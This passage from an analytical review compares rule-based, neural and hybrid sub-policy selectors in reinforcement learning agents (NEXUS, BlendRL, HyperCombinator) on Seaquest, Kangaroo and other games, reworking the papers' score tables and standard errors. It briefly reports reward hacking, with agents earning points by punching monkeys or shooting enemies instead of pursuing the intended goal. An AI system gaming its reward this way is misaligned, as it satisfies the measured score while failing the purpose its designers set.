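- Surfacing is admissible if oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard.

The network then picks the admissible sub-policy with the highest value. Emunds and colleagues wrote the rules by loosening the conditions of the rule-based version.

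These rules no longer test for a close enemy. They allow the same two sub-policies at the poster's first two moments, so only the network could have distinguished between those moments. The network can use distances, directions and anything else in the table of objects.

However, the rules now permit actions that the old ones required. With oxygen at 8, the rule-based selector has to surface, while the hybrid can keep fighting until the air runs out. The predicates also still limit the hybrid's choices. With oxygen at 12 and room for more divers, it can't start for the surface, even if the submarine is deep and the network rates surfacing highest.

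In Seaquest, the hybrid allows every choice that the rule-based selector makes, so in principle it could reproduce that selector exactly, and a purely neural selector could reproduce both. With fixed sub-policies, the best possible hybrid therefore earns at least as much discounted reward as the rule-based selector. But training may not find that hybrid, and the trained hybrid's average Seaquest score was no higher than the rule-based version's.

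The share of steps in which each sub-policy ran shows how much the hybrid depends on its network. The last column below is calculated from the other two. For example, if rescuing ran in 20% of all steps and in 30% of the steps where it was admissible, then it was admissible in 20 / 30, or about 67%, of all steps.

| Sub-policy | Share of all steps | Share of admissible steps | Admissible in |
|---|---|---|---|
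| Seaquest: rescue | 20% | 30% | 67% of steps |
| Seaquest: surface | 7% | 70% | 10% of steps |
| Kangaroo: collect fruit | 13% | 46% | 28% of steps |
| Kangaroo: handle enemies | 9% | 40% | 23% of steps |

Fighting is always admissible in Seaquest, so the network makes the final choice whenever rescuing or surfacing is admissible too. This happens in at least 67% of steps, and at most 77% if the two are never admissible together. In the remaining quarter to a third of steps, the rules alone select fighting. In Kangaroo, where the default is to navigate towards the top, the network makes the final choice in 28% to 51% of steps, provided that navigating is always admissible.

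The rules therefore leave the final choice unexplained in most Seaquest steps, not just in a few awkward cases.

The hybrid also chose not to surface in 30% of the steps in which it could have, or about 3% of all steps. The rule-based selector, which has the same surfacing condition, would have surfaced every time. Some of the hybrid's choices may have been sensible, such as staying down to kill a shark in the way, and others may have been reckless.

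Emunds and colleagues conclude that the network's choice is critical, because performance fell when they replaced it with a random one. This shows that the network is better than chance, but it doesn't show that the network is better than a rule. When two or three sub-policies are admissible, a random choice picks each one between a third and half of the time. The network's 30% rate for rescuing is close to that range, while its 70% rate for surfacing is far above it. The network therefore differs from chance most clearly in preferring to surface when it can, and one line of code could express that preference.

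A fairer test would hold the network's choices for at least 20 steps, like the random ones, and include a fixed priority order among the admissible sub-policies.

### Mixing a logical and a neural policy

*BlendRL* (Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) mixes a neural policy, which works from pixels, with a logical policy, whose weighted rules use a table of objects to choose single actions, as in NUDGE. A blending module gives the neural policy a weight β between 0 and 1 and the logical policy a weight of 1 − β, and the agent draws its action from the mixture. H²RL does something similar early in training, but BlendRL never discards the rules.

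Suppose β is 0.8, the neural policy gives "up" a probability of 0.1, and the logical policy gives it 0.9. The agent moves up with a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. If it does, the chance that the logical policy was responsible is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. A program could remove this doubt without changing the agent's behaviour by first drawing which policy acts and logging the result, but there would still be no reason for the outcome of the draw.

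The blending module can be a network or a set of weighted rules. The trained rules for Seaquest are:

| Condition | Favours | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy is close | neural | 0.98 |
| A missile is close | neural | 0.74 |
| A diver is visible | logical | 0.02 |
| Oxygen is low | logical | 0.02 |
| All the divers are aboard | logical | 1.0 |

These rules overlap, and every one that applies contributes to β. When an enemy is close and oxygen is low, the neural policy dominates because a weight of 0.98 far exceeds one of 0.02, whereas the rule-based NEXUS selector gives low oxygen priority over a close enemy. Training set the balance between these overlapping rules, and an observer can read it from the weights. Their conditions also hold by degrees instead of being strictly true or false, so β changes gradually as an enemy approaches.

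Readable blending rules didn't come at the expense of performance, since agents that used them earned about twice as much as agents with a neural blending module. But the training method works against clear traces. It adds a bonus,

−β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β),

which is zero when one policy has full control and largest when β is 0.5. Shindo and colleagues include it so that the agent doesn't abandon either policy, and it does so by favouring decisions that both policies share. They note that a designer could turn the module into a strict selector, with the neural policy acting whenever β is above 0.5 and the logical policy acting otherwise.

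Even a strict selector would reveal less about the agent's aims than the NEXUS rules do. BlendRL's neural policy optimizes the game's overall reward, so an observer would know that it took over because an enemy was close, but not whether the agent was trying to fight, flee or do something else. The logical policy can also be ambiguous. Its rules for going up for air and going down to a diver have weights of 0.21 and 0.22, so neither action is clearly preferred when both conditions are fully true.

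### Simple sub-policies with a neural selector

The HyperCombinator in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* (Wabartha and Pineau, 2024) does the reverse of NEXUS. A neural network selects one of a few readable sub-policies at every step. Each sub-policy multiplies every feature of a robot's state by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. For instance, one sub-policy might set the force on a joint in proportion to 2 × angle − 0.5 × speed.

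Many ordinary neural networks are also made of linear pieces, but they have far too many to inspect. Wabartha and Pineau found that a small standard network used about 950 different pieces in 1,000 steps. The HyperCombinator has at most 8 or 64, depending on the version, so a person can print all its coefficients in a table.

Unlike BlendRL, this method never mixes its sub-policies. It has a similar bonus to stop the network from relying on only one sub-policy, but the bonus applies to the network's average choice over many states, so each choice can be all-or-nothing as long as different states lead to different choices. The action can jump when the network switches sub-policies, but the researchers didn't find this to be a problem for stability.

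On a set of simulated control tasks, an agent with 8 linear sub-policies came within 3% of a standard neural agent's performance, or beat it, in 57% of the tasks. A version with 64 sub-policies did so in 78%. Both used a large network, with three layers of 1,024 units, to choose among the sub-policies. In mazes, where the robot had to navigate as well as control its legs, the agents needed more training than the standard one and failed more often. Wabartha and Pineau suggest that the harder selection problem may be one reason.

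They acknowledge that the selection isn't interpretable, which also limits what the coefficients can explain. If the active sub-policy multiplies speed by zero, speed has no direct effect on the force, but the network might have selected a different sub-policy at a different speed.

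## What does a rule-based selector cost or gain in performance?

In the ordinary versions of two Atari games, Emunds and colleagues found no clear difference in points between a rule-based selector with four yes-or-no tests and a neural network that uses the whole table of objects. When they removed the enemies from Seaquest, the rule-based agent's score more than quadrupled, while the neural agent's fell to zero.

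### The experiments

The main tests used Seaquest, Kangaroo and the survival game Crafter. In Kangaroo, monkeys attack the mother kangaroo and throw coconuts as she climbs towards her baby.

The three NEXUS agents used the same sub-policy rewards and differed mainly in their selectors. The researchers compared them with two standard agents, PQN and PPO, which each have a single policy and learn only from the game's points. PQN is the form of Q-learning that NEXUS extends. PPO is a widely used method that adjusts action probabilities directly, in small steps. The comparison includes PPO only for the Atari games.

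All the agents received the table of objects instead of the screen. The researchers trained each kind of agent six times with different random seeds, for 200 million frames in the Atari games and a billion in Crafter.

They measured points and an aligned goal score, which is progress towards the goal in the game's manual. This score is the number of divers collected in Seaquest and the share of the level completed in Kangaroo. The table shows the mean ± standard deviation across runs.

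| | Seaquest points | Divers collected | Kangaroo points | Level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 ± 101 | 6.7 ± 0.1 | 550 ± 354 | 33.3% ± 0.0 |
| PQN | 1,361 ± 295 | 4.8 ± 2.8 | 950 ± 280 | 47.3% ± 0.4 |
| NEXUS, neural selector | 2,101 ± 615 | 9.2 ± 4.2 | 1,889 ± 1,771 | 70.6% ± 28.8 |
| NEXUS, rule-based selector | 2,229 ± 173 | 12.4 ± 0.7 | 1,030 ± 553 | 83.8% ± 2.6 |
| NEXUS, hybrid selector | 2,186 ± 1,000 | 10.8 ± 2.9 | 909 ± 519 | 85.6% ± 12.8 |

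### Rules against a learned selector

The rule-based agent scored 128 points more than the neural one in Seaquest and 859 fewer in Kangaroo. To judge whether such a difference could be due to chance, one can compare it with its standard error:

standard error = √(s₁² / 6 + s₂² / 6)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations and 6 is the number of runs. For Seaquest this gives √(173² / 6 + 615² / 6), or about 261 points, so the difference is only 0.5 standard errors. In Kangaroo it is 1.1. Chance is usually a plausible explanation for anything under about two.

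The rules achieve better aligned goal scores in both games, but neither difference is clear, at 1.8 standard errors for divers and 1.1 for level completion.

The two selectors may still differ in performance. The neural agent's Kangaroo scores vary so much that the results are consistent with rules doing anything from lowering the score by about 2,400 points to raising it by about 650. It would take many more runs to find out whether the rules lower the score in this game.

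The rules seem to make training more consistent. In Seaquest, the variance of the neural agent's scores (the square of the standard deviation) is 12.6 times that of the rule-based agent's. If both agents' scores followed bell curves with equal variance, a ratio above 7.1 in either direction would occur only about 5% of the time. The ratio is 10 for Kangaroo points and over 100 for level completion. The likely reason is that a neural selector must learn its choices and may learn poor ones in some runs, while the rules are the same in every run. This consistency matters to a designer who can train only one agent.

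The comparison nearly isolates the selector, but a few other things changed too. Emunds and colleagues set λ, the weight on recorded rewards when training the sub-policies, to 0.65 with the rules and 0.5 with the neural selector. The neural selector also picks sub-policies at random early in training, so its sub-policies learn from different play.

The rules differ from the network in content as well as form, because they contain thresholds that the researchers set and knowledge from the manual. The results therefore compare one carefully edited list with one learned network. Testing GPT-4o's unedited drafts would help show how much the performance depends on the editing.

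In BlendRL, Shindo and colleagues found that readable blending rules performed better than a blending network. The rules used a table of objects and the network used pixels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selector either.

### Points and progress

In Kangaroo, the rule-based agent and PQN scored about the same, 1,030 and 950 points, but the rule-based agent completed 84% of the level on average and PQN only 47%. Emunds and colleagues describe PQN's behavior as reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend, such as by punching monkeys instead of climbing.

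In Seaquest, the equivalent is shooting enemies and ignoring the divers. Shindo and colleagues found that their PPO agents did this and never refilled their oxygen. They explain that the game penalizes surfacing without a diver, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to collect divers learns not to surface.

NEXUS has higher aligned goal scores partly because its sub-policies receive rewards tied to those goals. In Seaquest, its rescuing sub-policy receives a reward for collecting divers, which is what the score counts, and in Kangaroo, its climbing sub-policy receives one for moving up. PPO and PQN receive neither reward. But the rewards alone don't explain the result, because the single-network agents that Emunds and colleagues trained on the same rewards did far worse.

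The Seaquest measure also seems to count divers the submarine picks up but never delivers. With no enemies to shoot, the neural agent collected an average of 6.7 divers but scored no points. Delivering a full load earns points, so the agent apparently never delivered one.

The neural agent, which uses no rules, achieved most of the rule-based agent's improvement over PQN. In Seaquest, the rule-based agent scored 868 points more than PQN and the neural agent scored 739 more, or 85% of that gain. In Kangaroo, the neural agent achieved 64% of the gain in level completion. These percentages are rough because scores vary widely between runs, but they suggest that dividing the task into sub-policies matters more for performance than the choice of selector.

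That division also relies on human knowledge to choose the sub-policies and their rewards, while PPO and PQN had to learn everything from the score. The NEXUS agents have a separate network for each sub-policy, so they have several times as many weights as PQN. A fairer baseline would keep the hierarchy but remove the special rewards. Emunds and colleagues trained such an agent, called HPQN, but left it out of their table of exact scores.

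### When the game gets easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether trained agents can play easier versions of their games. It shares several authors with NEXUS, so it is separate evidence but not from an independent group.

One of their tests used Pong, where the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can infer the ball's position from the paddle's. The researchers kept this paddle still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This should make the game easier, but PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, apparently because it had learned to rely on the opponent's paddle.

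They also recruited people online to play 15 games. After 10 to 15 minutes of practice, the participants played the original game and then a modified version. On average, they did better on the modified version in 13 games, including Seaquest without enemies and Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts. PPO's score fell from 1,836 to 0 in the modified Seaquest and from 13,525 to 0 in the modified Kangaroo.

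An agent that has only ever earned points by fighting may score zero when the enemies are removed because its only source of points is gone, not necessarily because the change confused it. But the score also shows that the agent never learned the rest of the game, which a person can play after a few minutes' practice.

Emunds and colleagues removed the threats from both Atari games in the same way and tested their agents without retraining them:

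| | Seaquest points | Divers collected | Kangaroo points | Level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 4.7 ± 0.6 | 150 ± 212 | 33.3% ± 0.0 |
| PQN | 0 | 4.0 ± 1.5 | 339 ± 209 | 40.5% ± 13.6 |
| NEXUS, neural selector | 0 | 6.7 ± 6.8 | 551 ± 513 | 58.9% ± 30.9 |
| NEXUS, rule-based selector | 9,417 ± 4,363 | 41.0 ± 13.1 | 449 ± 147 | 52.0% ± 9.4 |
| NEXUS, hybrid selector | 2,483 ± 1,608 | 15.3 ± 9.0 | 675 ± 116 | 72.1% ± 16.9 |

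The study's strongest evidence for rules comes from Seaquest, where the rule-based agent leads the neural one by more than five standard errors. It leads because the game has no enemies, so the close-enemy rule never applies and the agent selects fighting only by default, when it has no reason to surface and no diver to rescue.

The neural selector has no such guarantee. It learned its values in games full of enemies, where fighting earned points, and was never trained on an empty sea, so it may keep choosing to fight when no enemies are present.

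The hybrid's result supports this explanation. Its rules always permit fighting, so its network can make the same mistake. It scored about a quarter as much as the rule-based agent. The two scores differ by 3.7 standard errors, although Emunds and colleagues describe the agents as similarly robust.

The results in Kangaroo are less encouraging. The rule-based agent completed 83.8% of the ordinary level but only 52.0% of the one without threats, about the same as the neural agent. That is a drop of more than a third, though Emunds and colleagues call the drops in this game small.

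The networks that climb and collect fruit may have got stuck because they were never trained on a level without threats. The rules are probably not at fault, since with no monkeys or coconuts nearby, the selector should choose one of these networks instead of the sub-policy for handling enemies.

The hybrid did best in this version of Kangaroo, beating the rule-based agent in level completion by 2.5 standard errors. One possible reason is that if the fruit-collecting network got stuck beside a piece of fruit, the rules would keep selecting it, while the hybrid could switch back to climbing. Logging the selected sub-policies would be a way to check this. In the ordinary games, the hybrid and the rule-based agent don't differ clearly on any of the four measures.

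When the researchers removed the need to drink in Crafter, all three NEXUS agents did as well as before or better. One of them used a neural selector, so the rules weren't necessary for robustness in this test.

Emunds and colleagues also trained agents on Pong, Breakout and Freeway, and found that NEXUS performed about as well as the standard agents. They point out that these games are simpler and don't really require separate sub-policies. The results suggest that the hierarchy hurts performance little in such games, but they are a weak test of the selector.

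### Agents whose rules choose single actions

When readable rules choose every action, not just the sub-policy, the effect on performance depends heavily on the task. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) compared neural agents with decision trees that had at most 16 possible outcomes. A tree did better than the networks in 4 of 17 environments. At balancing a pole, where higher scores are better, the best tree scored 494 and the neural agent trained with PPO scored 493. At swinging a pendulum upright, where higher is also better, the best tree scored −207 and the PPO agent scored −149.

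Emunds and colleagues compared NEXUS with NUDGE, BlendRL and SCoBots, three systems in which readable rules choose some or all of the actions. The rules in SCoBots are decision trees, and its scores come from earlier publications.

| | Seaquest | Seaquest, no enemies | Kangaroo | Kangaroo, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 47 ± 23 | 113 ± 100 | 1,522 ± 662 | 1,967 ± 291 |
| BlendRL | 2,139 ± 1,636 | 24,756 ± 29,438 | 1,956 ± 888 | 1,944 ± 301 |
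| SCoBots | 1,055 ± 273 | 0 | 2,777 ± 1,332 | 0 |
| NEXUS, rule-based selector | 2,229 ± 173 | 9,417 ± 4,363 | 1,030 ± 553 | 449 ± 147 |

BlendRL and NUDGE are clearly better than the rule-based NEXUS agent at climbing in Kangaroo. In the ordinary game, level completion was 102% for BlendRL, 110% for NUDGE and 84% for NEXUS. Without threats, it was 118%, 102% and 52%, respectively. Some figures exceed 100%, presumably because some runs continued into another level.

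BlendRL also scored much higher on average than NEXUS in Seaquest without enemies, and it collected more divers (55.6 ± 43.0 against 41.0 ± 13.1). But the standard deviation of its score is larger than the average, so a few runs must have done extremely well and others badly. If BlendRL had six runs, its lead in score is 1.3 standard errors. It may have had only three, since runs of 100%, 100% and 105% would give exactly its published Kangaroo completion of 101.7 ± 2.9. With three runs, the lead is 0.9 standard errors.

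SCoBots scored nothing in either simplified game, which shows that readable rules alone don't make an agent robust. But across a larger set of games, Blüml and colleagues found that SCoBots lost about 20% of their performance overall, less than any other agent they tested.

### Does hand-built logic explain the difference?

Emunds and colleagues attribute the success of NUDGE and BlendRL in the simplified games to large amounts of hand-built logic. They argue that writing rules for individual actions takes much more work than writing a selector and a few rewards. Their argument is partly convincing.

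Their example is a rule for firing at an enemy in Seaquest. NUDGE has such rules but scored only 47 points in ordinary Seaquest and 113 without enemies, so detailed logic was clearly not enough for a high score.

The logic can be very short in Kangaroo, where both rivals did well. Shindo and colleagues print three action rules for BlendRL. The kangaroo climbs if it is on a ladder, goes right if it is to the left of one, and goes left if it is to the right of one. These rules are at most as long as the Seaquest selector in NEXUS, and they also explain each movement. If the rules that Emunds and colleagues tested were similar, excessive complexity is not a good objection to them in this game.

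The argument about labour is stronger. GPT-4o wrote BlendRL's rules, but only after the researchers had described each one in English, such as "Go up to rescue if full divers are collected." Shindo and colleagues also tested how much GPT-4o depended on sample rules from another game. It produced the right rules in all ten attempts for each game when given five good examples, and in none when given no examples. For NEXUS, GPT-4o worked from the manual and the state definition, but the researchers then edited its drafts substantially, so both systems needed human work, though to different degrees.

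The results suggest that the best place for readable rules depends on the game. Walking to a ladder and climbing it is easy to describe in rules, so using a neural network for it may reduce both clarity and performance. Fighting in Seaquest requires precise aiming and dodging, and NUDGE, which has no neural policy, did very badly there.

Scores from different papers can't establish whether a rule-based selector improves or reduces performance. Shindo and colleagues report 12,619 points for BlendRL in Kangaroo, more than six times the figure from Emunds and colleagues, but with the falling coconuts turned off, the first level repeated and the starting position randomized. For Seaquest without enemies, Shindo and colleagues report 113 ± 106, compared with 24,756 in the later paper by Emunds and colleagues. These two numbers may not be on the same scale, since Shindo and colleagues give BlendRL's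 return in ordinary Seaquest as 4,204 in one table and 39.9 in another.

### How good are these scores?

Emunds and colleagues describe NEXUS as competitive with deep reinforcement learning. It is competitive with the PPO and PQN agents in their experiments, but those agents score low by the usual standards for these games. Blüml and colleagues trained PPO for the same number of frames on the original Atari games, using the screen as input. Their agent scored 13,525 in Kangaroo, about 25 times the score of the PPO agent in the NEXUS experiments, and 1,836 in Seaquest, about twice that agent's score. Another standard agent, a variant of the deep Q-network, scored 18,170 in Seaquest, eight times the score of the rule-based NEXUS agent.

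Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the input. The training settings and game software also differ, and Blüml and colleagues average only the middle half of the scores. A high score in Kangaroo isn't necessarily a sign of good play either, because agents can earn it by fighting instead of rescuing the baby. Because the baselines are low, the experiments still don't show whether a rule-based selector would limit the performance of a much stronger agent.

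A comparison with people is even less certain. Emunds and colleagues cite scores by professional game testers as their human baseline, using the formula

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / |human − random|

where 0 is the level of random play and 1 is the level of the human players. For Seaquest and Kangaroo, their table gives only raw points. Shindo and colleagues list human scores of 4,425 for Seaquest and 2,739 for Kangaroo, and random scores of 215.5 and 100, without giving a source for the human figures. By those numbers, the rule-based agent reaches (2,229 − 215.5) / (4,425 − 215.5), or about 48% of human performance in Seaquest, and about 35% in Kangaroo. Professional testers would probably have scored higher, which would make the percentages lower.

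The scores may also not be on the same scale. The testers played the original games, while the NEXUS agents played JAXAtari's re-implementations. The percentages are meaningful only if both versions award the same points and end the game under the same conditions. The 9,417 points in Seaquest are more than twice the listed human score, but this comparison needs the same caution, because they were scored without enemies and the testers played with them.
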